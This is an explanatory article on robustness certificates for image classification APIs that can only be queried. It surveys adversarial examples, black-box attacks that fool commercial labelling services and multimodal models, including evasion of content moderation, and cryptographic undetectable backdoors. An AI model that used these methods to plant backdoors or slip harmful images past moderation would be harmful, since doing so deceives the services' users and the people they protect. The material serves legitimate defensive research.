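# Robustness guarantees for image classification APIs that can only be queried

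## Image classification APIs, adversarial examples and robustness certificates

An image classification API is a web service that takes an image and returns labels for what it shows, usually with a confidence score for each. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai all sell one. The model stays on the provider's servers, so customers can query it but cannot inspect it or train it further.

Someone can make an image classifier return a different label by deliberately making a small change to a picture, often one too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration below a stated size changes the label. Most methods for obtaining one require training the model for that purpose, which an API customer cannot do. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to build a certified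 classifier around a service that the user can only query, and reports tests on the services of four companies.

### One call to a service

Amazon's service, Rekognition, takes a JPEG or PNG file and returns a list of labels, each with a score from 0 to 100. In the example on AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page, one picture gets 98.46 for "lighthouse", 79.21 for "rock" and 75.06 for "sea". Those scores add up to about 253, so they are not shares of one total. A typical research classifier instead spreads a total probability of 1 over a fixed set of classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet, the photograph collection that most of the experiments use.

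The list is also incomplete. By default, Amazon's service leaves out every label with a confidence below 55%, so a label at 54% looks the same as one at zero. Google Cloud returns ten labels by default, with scores from 0 to 1. Its sample response for a photograph of a street gives scores only for "Street" (0.87), "Snapshot" (0.85), "Town" (0.85), "Night" (0.80) and "Alley" (0.71). In *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI*, the research group labsix described this as a "partial information" setting, in which an outsider gets scores for only a few likely classes.

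A guarantee that the answer stays the same requires a single answer. Salman and colleagues used only the label with the highest score, but several labels can tie for it. In an example from Amazon's documentation, a picture of a tulip has "flower", "plant" and "tulip" all at exactly 99.0562. When Amazon's service returned a tie, Salman and colleagues used whichever label came first. Under that rule, a switch from "tulip" to "flower" counts as a changed label, although both are right.

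### Who can reach what

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), uses "query access" to mean the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions, as customers do with models hosted by a cloud company. In the black-box setting, a person has query access and knows almost nothing else about the model. White-box access means full knowledge of the system. For image classifiers, the most important part is the weights, the numbers fixed by training, because anyone who has them can compute gradients. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises or falls as each pixel value changes.

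| Access | What a person can do with it | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Send images and read the labels | Provider, customer, attacker |
| Labels with scores | Also watch the confidence move as the image changes | Provider; customer and attacker where the service returns scores |
| Weights and gradients | Compute how each pixel value affects each score | Provider |
| Control of training | Change the model itself | Provider |

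Many real systems return only the label, without scores, according to labsix's *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, but image services often disclose scores for their top labels, according to *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025).

The table lists the attacker beside the customer because anyone can open an account. Attackers can work without access to the model's gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel. If the service returns scores, they can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and recording how the score moves. If it returns only labels, they search along the boundary where the label changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports misleading commercial labelling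 services using labels alone. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft adversarial examples and send them to the service, because adversarial examples often work on more than one model.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Researchers had constructed adversarial examples against simple spam filters by 2004, before modern image classifiers existed. In 2013, two groups, led by Szegedy and Biggio, independently found an effective way to generate them by following gradients. Szegedy's group showed that deep neural networks for image classification were easy to manipulate this way.

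"Slightly altered" needs a measure before anyone can prove anything about it. A colour image is a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A change to the image is a list of the same length, δ, with one entry for each number. Two measures of its size recur throughout the field:

- The ℓ2 norm is the root of the summed squares, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of entries. It is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to d dimensions.
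- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign.

If an image has only four numbers and they change by 0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0.2, the squares of the changes are 0.01, 0, 0.04 and 0.04. These sum to 0.09, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is 0.3. The largest absolute change is 0.2, so the ℓ∞ norm is 0.2.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can differ greatly on a real picture. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size in research, has 150,528 numbers, and an ordinary image file stores each of them in steps of 1/255. Brightening the whole picture by one step is a change with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004, but its ℓ2 norm is about 1.5 because the small squares add up over so many entries. If only one number changes, from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. The faint brightening is therefore the larger of the two changes in the ℓ2 norm, but 255 times smaller than the other in the ℓ∞ norm.

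Most of the guarantees that matter for APIs use the ℓ2 norm, and 0.5 is a typical distance in the experiments. This distance is small. It lets an attacker change 25 of the image's numbers by 0.1 each, or all 150,528 by about a third of an 8-bit intensity step each.

### Empirical and certified defences

Researchers supported many of their proposed defences against adversarial examples by running the attacks they knew of and showing that the classifier kept much of its accuracy. A defence that rests on this kind of evidence is called empirical.

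Empirical defences have a poor record. Some cleaned up the image before classification. Guo and colleagues cropped and rescaled images or rebuilt them from patches, Xu and colleagues reduced the colour depth, and Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser to remove the adversarial changes. Salman and colleagues report that stronger attacks later broke all of these defences. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented another 13 defences.

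Much of the fault lay in the testing, which tended to use well-known attacks, whereas a real opponent would design one for the specific defence. Several defences in effect only masked the gradient, which stalled attacks that followed it. Athalye and colleagues got past these defences by replacing the masked gradient with an approximation. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels, has a much better record. However, it does not rule out a stronger attack that nobody has thought of yet.

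More testing would not close the gap either. Even if each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 color image can only stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are 3 to the power of 150,528 possible versions, a number with more than 71,000 digits. This is why some researchers turned from testing to proofs.

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change to an image up to a stated size, including changes that no known attack uses. For a classifier g, an image x and a distance R, the proof shows that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ whose ℓ2 norm is less than R. The distance R is called the certified radius. It is specific to the image and the classifier, so another image sent to the same classifier may have a larger radius or none at all. The guarantee holds against an attacker with the full weights and unlimited computing power as well as against an anonymous API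 user, provided that they can only alter the image.

A customer has only the picture that arrived, which someone may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because the distance between two pictures is the same in both directions. If the received picture has a certified radius of 0.5 and the original is less than 0.5 away, the original would have received the same label.

A certificate does not show that the label is right. A classifier can label a cat as a dog and have a large certified radius for that answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least some stated size. Suppose a classifier labels four of five test images correctly, with radii of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1, and labels the fifth incorrectly with a radius of 0.9. Its certified accuracy is 40% at a radius of 0.5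 and 20% at a radius of 1.0. The fifth image is excluded at every radius because its label is wrong. Under any attack that changes each image by a distance of at most 0.5, the classifier still labels at least 40% of the images correctly.

Certified accuracy in real experiments falls in the same way as the radius grows. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on noisy ImageNet images. Salman and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 62% at a radius of 0.25 and 29% at a radius of 1.5. The certificates come from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Each certificate has a small chance of error, which the user sets in advance. Most other certified defences compute bounds during training and, in general, do not scale to networks and datasets of this size.

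### The question

Both kinds of defence usually begin with training. Adversarial training does so by definition, and Cohen and colleagues also trained their network for the purpose. In *Denoised smoothing*, a post on Microsoft Research's website about the 2020 paper, Salman, Sun and colleagues consider users who cannot train the classifier. Their opening diagram shows a public image classification API correctly labelling a picture of an elephant. In the caption, they ask whether users can get "any robustness guarantees" from such a classifier with query access alone. In a companion animation, the words "no robustness guaranteed" appear under the correct label.

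Salman and colleagues describe two parties who might want robustness guarantees for an existing image classification service. A customer may be satisfied with the service on ordinary images but want predictions that also hold up against altered ones. The customer has no access to the model's weights or gradients and no say in its training. The provider has full access and could train a robust model, but would then have to maintain and retrain two models and validate each separately, so would rather offer a robust version of the existing service. According to Salman and colleagues, nobody had investigated this problem before, because earlier work on provable robustness had concentrated on how to train robust models.

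A method that leaves the model unchanged would suit both the provider and the customer, but it would suit the provider better, because the provider can use the model's gradients to tune whatever runs in front of it. The customer has to tune against another model and hope that the result carries over. In both cases, Salman and colleagues' guarantee applies to a new classifier, which consists of the existing model and the steps added around it. A customer who sends a picture straight to the API, without those steps, gets the same label as before, with no guarantee.

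## What providers promise and how their services have been fooled

Cloud companies usually offer customers a service-level agreement, which typically covers uptime, the share of a month in which the service answers requests. A wrong label still counts as an answer, so an uptime commitment does not cover misclassifications caused by altered images.

A confidence score applies only to the exact picture the customer sent, so it is not a commitment either. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that API outputs can depend on the provider's updates, so even that picture may get a different answer later.

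The best evidence of how these services handle altered pictures therefore comes from tests. Researchers have published such tests since 2017, first on Google's labelling service and more recently on general-purpose models that accept images.

### Google Cloud Vision, 2017 to 2022

In the earliest test, which required no skill in attacking, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added impulse noise to ImageNet photographs, replacing randomly chosen pixels with extreme values. They report in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* that corrupting an average of 14.25% of the pixels was enough to change the service's output, although a person could still see what the picture showed. When they applied a noise filter to the noisy pictures before submitting them, the service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals.

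People can easily see that much random noise, but deliberate changes can be far fainter. By 2018, labsix had used queries alone to make Google's service return a wrong label that the group had chosen, even though the service disclosed scores for only a few labels.

Later attacks needed very few queries. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), Cai, Song and colleagues took 100 photographs that Google's service labelled correctly and altered each colour value by at most 12 on a 0–255 scale (an ℓ∞ limit of about 0.047). This changed the top label on 91% of the photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. They cite 8 queries per image for a similar experiment with TREMBA, an attack that Huang and Zhang published in 2019.

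Cai and colleagues knew neither the model behind the service nor its full list of labels, which differs greatly from ImageNet's. On three research classifiers trained on ImageNet, the same method changed the label on at least 99.8% of images with about 1.2 queries each, though with a looser limit of 16 grey levels. Google's secrecy may have made the attack harder, but not by much. A cap on queries per customer would not have stopped it either.

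The 91% success rate comes from only 100 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Cai and colleagues also counted any change of the top label as a success. Some of those changes may have been between two correct labels, such as "tulip" and "flower", so the figure may overstate how often the answer became wrong.

### General multimodal models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sell access to multimodal models, which accept pictures along with text and reply in text. Customers can use these models as image classifiers by prompting them to name or describe what a picture shows, so they no longer have to buy a dedicated labelling service.

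Multimodal large language models share image classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples. They first pass each picture through an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into a list of numbers. According to Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, developers often reuse encoders that they have already trained on large image collections, and adversarial examples made for ordinary classifiers can mislead these encoders too. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video, and 36 assume an attacker with black-box access.

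In September 2026 Nie and colleagues reported tests on ten commercial models and 14 other widely used ones. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with a different photograph and altered the first so that a model would describe it as the second. A picture of a butterfly, for example, was meant to be described as a person in bed with cats. No colour value could change by more than 16 levels, or about 6% of the full range. They prepared the pictures without querying the models they were testing.

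A free-text reply has no top label to compare, so Nie and colleagues compare descriptions instead. The model under test describes both the altered picture and the photograph it is supposed to resemble, and a separate language model rates how close the two descriptions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues count a rating above 0.5 as a success. They instruct the rating model to reserve 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details.

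By this measure the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against the ten commercial models, with rates from 62.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for xAI's Grok. Amazon's Nova 2, which Nie and colleagues placed in the other group, described the wrong scene in 73.1% of cases. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 had the lowest rate of all 24 models, at 49.2%.

For six of the commercial models they also tried smaller changes:

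| Model | 8 grey levels | 12 grey levels | 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The rates at 8 and 12 grey levels are all whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 100 images, so differences of a few points between models mean little at those limits. But halving the limit from 16 to 8 clearly lowered the average success rate, by about two fifths, though the attack still worked almost half the time. Even a limit of 8 grey levels is much looser than those used in certification. On a 224-by-224 image it allows a change with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 12, while certificates typically cover 0.5.

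Two further experiments did not depend on a judge's sense of similarity. In one, Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions with known answers about altered pictures. Average accuracy, with partial credit, fell from 60.7% on the original pictures to 16.1% on the altered ones, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 50.3% to 12.1%.

The other concerned content moderation, where a company may rely on a model to keep harmful pictures off its site. Nie and colleagues took images from UnsafeBench, a collection for testing image safety classifiers, and asked the models whether each one was unsafe. They counted only images that were in fact unsafe, which showed illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the originals as unsafe, but only 9.1% of the altered versions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were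 65.7% and 1.0%. The models sometimes supported the wrong verdict with an innocent description, such as a decorated kitchen in place of a violent scene.

This is closer to ordinary classification than the captioning test, since the model chooses between only two answers, one of which is correct. It also shows that a customer can have a serious problem even if the attacker does not care which wrong answer the model gives.

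### Upgrades, longer reasoning and image filters

Comparing versions of a model can show whether updates fix the problem. In May 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues tested two versions from each of three companies for *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026). They used 1,000 pairs of images, a limit of 16 grey levels and the same rule for success, a similarity rating above 0.5. The table gives the results for their own attack and for MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack in their comparison.

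| Older and newer version | Wang and colleagues' attack | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | 92.5% → 60.8% | 87.9% → 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 → Gemini 3.1 | 81.3% → 70.2% | 72.9% → 62.5% |
| Claude 4.6 → Claude 4.7 | 69.2% → 76.5% | 67.1% → 72.4% |

The newer Claude was easier to fool than the older one. The gap was more than seven percentage points, which sampling error is unlikely to explain, because with 1,000 pairs the error on each rate is about three points either way. The pattern also held for six of the eight attacks that Wang and colleagues tried. The other two almost never worked on either version.

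OpenAI's and Google's models moved in the opposite direction, and OpenAI's improved a great deal. The results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that updates do not necessarily make a model more robust, but not the stronger claim that newer models are generally worse. They also do not show why the rates changed, because the companies changed many things between versions and Wang and colleagues could observe only the replies.

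GPT-5.4's improvement may also be temporary. In May the best attack on it succeeded 60.8% of the time, and in September Nie and colleagues reported 77.2% for theirs at the same limit. In the September experiments, M-Attack, from 2025, succeeded only 29.1% of the time against GPT-5.4. Someone who had tested the model with M-Attack alone might have called it fairly robust, the same mistake that researchers made with many empirical defences.

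Some models can also reason at length before they answer, and customers can pay for more reasoning. Nie and colleagues compared five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no consistent benefit. On GPT-5.5, attacks succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to expect longer reasoning to protect the customer. If the encoder has already turned the picture into misleading numbers, the model is reasoning from bad evidence.

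Filtering the image first is another easy option. It worked against random noise in 2017 but seems to do much less against deliberate changes. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked an openly available model that matches pictures with captions. The attack spoiled 52.5% of the matches that the model had originally got right, compared with 49.7% after JPEG compression and 50.7% after reducing the colour depth. The comparison with image classification is imperfect because the attack also changed a word in the caption, which an image filter cannot repair. Still, success against random noise is not enough evidence that a filter will protect an API from deliberate changes.

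### How far the success rates can be trusted

Tests on live services are hard to repeat. Both 2026 studies include MPCAttack and another earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, and both ran them with the same limit on photographs from the same competition. The results differ considerably:

| Model and attack | Wang and colleagues, May | Nie and colleagues, September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, M-Attack-V2 | 36.9% | 46.5% |
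| GPT-5.4, MPCAttack | 38.3% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1, M-Attack-V2 | 43.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1, MPCAttack | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude 4.6, M-Attack-V2 | 64.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.6, MPCAttack | 67.1% | 76.7% |

Every rate is higher in the September study, by 5 to 23 points. Several differences in set-up could contribute. Wang and colleagues used the companies' official APIs, whereas Nie and colleagues used OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many providers. The photographs that the altered pictures had to resemble were drawn at random. "Gemini 3.1" is the name of a family of models, and Nie and colleagues' list of identifiers shows that they used a preview of the lightweight Flash-Lite version. Their main results are for Grok 4.3, but the only Grok model on the list is Grok 4.1.

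Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between two. The Claude result is fairly reliable, since Wang and colleagues tested both versions the same way. The rise from 60.8% to 77.2% on GPT-5.4 is less certain, because the two older attacks also did 5 to 10 points better in Nie and colleagues' tests. The newer attack probably accounts for much of the increase, but not necessarily all.

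The scoring rule can make an attack look stronger than it is, because a rating just above 0.5 allows a fairly loose match. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a toy fire engine to pass for geese on water, several models described geese beside a colourful dock, which was apparently left over from the fire engine. This would have misled a customer who needed only the main subject, but the description still reflected part of the original picture. When Nie and colleagues raised the threshold in steps up to 0.9, success rates fell, and many approached zero at the strictest settings.

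The same rule can also make an attack look weaker, because it counts only the intended wrong answer as a success. One altered picture was supposed to look like a marina, but Google's Gemma 3 described a crowded street with buses. The rule counts this as a failed attack, even though the description is useless to a customer. In moderation, any harmless description is enough for the attacker. The tests also allowed only one attempt at each picture, with no feedback from the model. A real attacker with an account can submit a picture, see that it failed and try another, as Cai and colleagues did with Google's service.

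In a few of the examples that Nie and colleagues print, a model's response described the altered image as surreal, distorted or digitally manipulated. Responses from Seed 2.0, the model with the lowest success rate in that study, did so more than once. A customer could treat such remarks as a warning, though they appeared only occasionally and nobody had asked the models to check for alterations.

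Nie and colleagues caution that their rates describe the models and settings they tested, and do not show that every other model or application is equally vulnerable. A customer therefore cannot take 77.1% as the failure rate of a particular service, especially on pictures that nobody has tampered with, but the tests provide no better estimate.

### When the default is not enough

The default is adequate for many uses. When someone sorts holiday photographs, nobody is trying to fool the classifier, and an occasional wrong label does little harm. That changes when other people supply the pictures and benefit from a wrong answer, as in content moderation.

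Providers can watch for customers who send suspicious streams of queries, but the attacks described here give them little to detect. Cai and colleagues needed about three queries per picture. Nie and colleagues needed none before sending the altered picture itself, which they prepared in about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Customers therefore cannot count on the provider to notice that kind of picture being prepared.

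Some customers will also have a legal reason to care about robustness, because the European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk AI systems. Such systems include certain ones used for biometric identification, recruitment and the safe running of critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to do so consistently throughout their lifecycle. It explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err, and requires technical measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

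The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system. A company that builds such a system around another company's image API and sells it under its own name is normally the provider, even though it has never seen the model's weights. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with the supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. If the agreement covered only uptime, the provider would have little evidence that its system is robust.

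Article 15 sets no minimum distance and does not require a mathematical proof. A company could try to meet it with testing, monitoring, human review or a mix of these. A certificate would be one piece of evidence among others.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

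## Which guarantees can be drawn from queries alone

A customer could want any of three guarantees. The strictest is that the API gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of a given image. Queries cannot prove this unless the customer already knows something about the model. A weaker guarantee is that the API's label rarely changes under random noise. The third is that a new classifier, which the customer builds around the API, gives the same label to every image within a stated distance. Queries can support the second and third guarantees.

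### Why queries cannot prove that the API's label is constant

Suppose a customer queries a picture and 1,000 slightly different versions of it, and the API labels them all "cat". An altered API could label one further version, which the customer never sent, "dog" and agree with the real API on every other image. Both APIs would give identical answers to all 1,001 queries, so any rule that issues a certificate based on those answers would issue it for both. The altered API's certificate would be false.

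Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because the two APIs' answers match at every step and the customer would send the same next query to both. Choosing queries at random helps very little. If there are N versions within the distance and the exception is equally likely to be any of them, n queries find it with probability at most n/N. A method that certifies the real API 99% of the time would therefore wrongly certify the altered one at least 99% − n/N of the time, on average over the possible exceptions.

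Image files store whole grey levels, so N is finite and a customer could in principle query every image within the allowed distance. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. The customer can change up to 16,256 of them by one grey level each and stay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, because √16,256/255 is just under 0.5. The number of images this allows has more than 27,000 digits. A customer who had sent a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have tried a number of images with only 27 digits.

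Queries can disprove a claim that a classifier is robust within a given radius of an image. One altered image within that radius that receives a different label is enough, and its distance from the original is an upper limit on any certified radius around the original. A failed search for such an image gives no lower limit.

### Knowledge that would make a proof possible

A customer who could rule out peculiar functions like the altered API might still get a proof. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) studied whether a user can certify a third party's classifier with a limited number of queries. They found types of classifier for which a finite number of queries is enough, and some simple types for which no fixed number is enough.

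Prior knowledge about the classifier can help. Suppose the inputs are points on a sheet of paper and the customer knows that the classifier divides the sheet along one straight line. The customer can draw a triangle around the region of interest and query its three corners. If all three get the same label, so does every point inside, because any straight line that cuts through the triangle separates one corner from another. Ashtiani and colleagues use the term "witness set" for points whose labels settle the question in this way. This example depends on the boundary being straight, which cannot be guaranteed for a deep network behind an API.

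A more realistic assumption is that the customer knows a Lipschitz constant L for the API's scores, meaning that no score can change by more than L times the distance between two images. Suppose the top label scores 0.87, the runner-up scores 0.47 and L is 0.2 per unit of ℓ2 distance. Over a distance R, the top score can fall by at most 0.2R and any other score can rise by at most 0.2R, so the gap of 0.40 cannot close before R reaches 1. In general, the label is constant within a distance equal to the gap divided by 2L, so the customer would need only one query to compute a certificate.

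Providers could supply such a constant. Researchers have built networks with a deliberate limit on steepness, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the limit mathematically certifies robustness. A provider could also try to compute a bound from the weights. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) defines a certification procedure as a function of the network, a point and a distance, but the customer does not have the network.

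The customer also cannot confirm a Lipschitz constant L that the provider states. If two images are a distance D apart and their scores differ by Δ, then L is at least Δ/D. But queries cannot prove an upper limit on L, because the score may change faster between images the customer did not query. The customer would have to trust the provider or an auditor with access to the model.

### Estimating the steepness from samples

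In 2018 Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that replaces the unknown constant with an estimate. It computes the gradient at many random points near the image and uses the largest values to estimate the steepest slope there. From that slope it estimates a distance within which the label should not change. An API customer has no access to gradients and would have to approximate them by changing one input value at a time, which would take 150,528 extra queries per sampled point for a 224×224 colour image.

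*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple example in which the CLEVER score fails. It places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, easily fooled network. The staircase rounds each pixel value to one of 255 steps, much as an 8-bit image file does, so the network works almost as before. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, which a random point almost never hits. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

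CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase with sudden jumps has none. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very short, steep ramp, which gave the function a Lipschitz constant. By shortening the ramps, he could make the chance of sampling a point on a ramp as small as he liked. He concluded that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) points out that the method samples many randomly altered images, so it is likely to escape small regions where the gradient is misleading. The method also uses the network's raw scores, before the final step that can flatten them. These are reasonable answers to some kinds of gradient masking, but a staircase covers the whole input space, and the paper treats it as a separate case. Goodfellow accepts that someone who knows about the staircase could remove it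 and get a reasonable estimate. An API customer cannot know whether the service contains one, and cannot tell from the CLEVER score when the method has failed.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) report in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that CLEVER's estimated safe distance is often larger than the distance to a known adversarial example. The score cannot certify an API's robustness, though it may still help a developer compare models whose internals are known.

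### Backdoors that no query can reveal

Testing can miss more than a single exceptional image. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest provider could build a classifier with a weakness next to every input that no feasible amount of testing would find. This weakness, called a backdoor, is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input.

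Their construction uses digital signatures, the same technology that lets a computer check that a software update really came from its maker. The maker signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. The provider uses this as follows:

1. The provider takes any existing classifier and generates a pair of keys.
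2. It treats the bits of each input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y and a string σ with the length of a signature.
3. The new classifier checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together. If it is not, the classifier returns the original classifier's answer. If it is, the classifier returns the answer that y stands for.
4. To change the answer for some input, the holder of the secret key sets y to the desired answer, signs w and y, and writes the signature into σ.

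The alteration affects at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature. In a picture, the provider could use the lowest bit of 513 colour values, enough for y and a 512-bit signature. Each value changes by at most one grey level, so the total change has an ℓ2 norm of at most √513/255, or about 0.09. This is invisible and far smaller than the distance of 0.5 that certificates typically cover.

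Assuming only that one-way functions exist, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that is "black-box undetectable". One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. "Black-box undetectable" means that any efficient algorithm that can only query the classifier reaches a given verdict with almost the same probability on the original and the backdoored version. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter, which sets how hard the backdoor's digital signatures are to forge. The probabilities are almost the same if their difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that parameter.

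The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a customer who found such an input would have forged a signature. Even someone who reads the backdoored classifier's code cannot feasibly find an input on which the two disagree, although the code may reveal that it checks for a signature. A customer who recorded a thousand altered images that triggered the backdoor could not use them to make a new one.

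Even if the original classifier were perfectly robust, its backdoored version would have an adversarial example near every input. The backdoored version would still almost always pass any efficient query-based test that the original passed. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness. The objection about curiosities does not apply here, because the holder of the key can compute the harmful image immediately without searching for it.

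None of this is evidence that any commercial image service contains a backdoor. The construction requires someone who can alter the deployed model, which in practice means the provider or an intruder. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only tamper with the training data has less power. The paper considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. This limits who could have planted such a backdoor, but it does not help API customers, who normally lack the model weights and labelled examples of triggers that Kaneko's defender has.

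Access to the weights may not be enough to rule out a backdoor either. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also built backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights and training data. The provider runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements one of these designs, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers. However, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the random Fourier features design, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the key gives its holder no real advantage. The signature construction does not have this problem when the original classifier is robust, and it is the one that matters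 for customers who can only send queries.

### How rarely the label changes under random noise

A guarantee about random noise is much easier to get because it allows exceptions. The customer adds fresh noise to the image 1,000 times and queries each copy. Suppose that all 1,000 copies get the original label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get a different label, each query misses them with a probability of 1 − p, and all 1,000 queries miss them with a probability of (1 − p)^1000. The customer then finds the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.1%:

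(1 − p)^1000 = 0.001, so p = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069.

If the true share were 0.69% or higher, the chance of all 1,000 copies agreeing would be at most 0.1%. The customer can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that the share is below about 0.69%. With 10,000 agreeing copies the limit would be about 0.069%, and more queries would lower it further, but never to zero. The calculation also requires independent trials, so the API must not change its answers in response to earlier queries.

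An attacker needs only one image with the wrong label and can search for it deliberately, so a share far smaller than 0.69% would be enough. Suppose the classifier's boundary is flat and only 0.013 away from the image, and the customer samples random changes evenly from all those with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can cross it with a change about one-fortieth the size of the largest random ones. A random change spreads its length over 150,528 directions, so its typical size along any one of them is only about 0.5/√150,528, or 0.0013. To cross the boundary, it would have to go ten times that far in the right direction. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10^23, so the customer would in practice never see the label change.

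*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a more refined version of this test, a tool called PROVERO that needs only query access. It checks the "adversarial density", the share of nearby inputs that are adversarial examples. The user chooses a threshold for the density, a margin of error and a failure probability, and PROVERO reports whether the density is below the threshold.

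The number of queries needed depends heavily on how fine a distinction the user wants. For a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and a failure probability of 1%, Baluta and colleagues calculate that simple sampling would take more than 55 million queries. On a large network, this would take over 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. PROVERO reduces the number of samples by running a series of smaller tests and stopping as soon as one is conclusive, and it handled large networks within an hour.

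Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest distance at which the density stays below a very low threshold. This distance correlated strongly with how far attacks with white-box access had to alter an image, so it could help a customer choose between two services. But they caution that it is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so it is not a certified radius.

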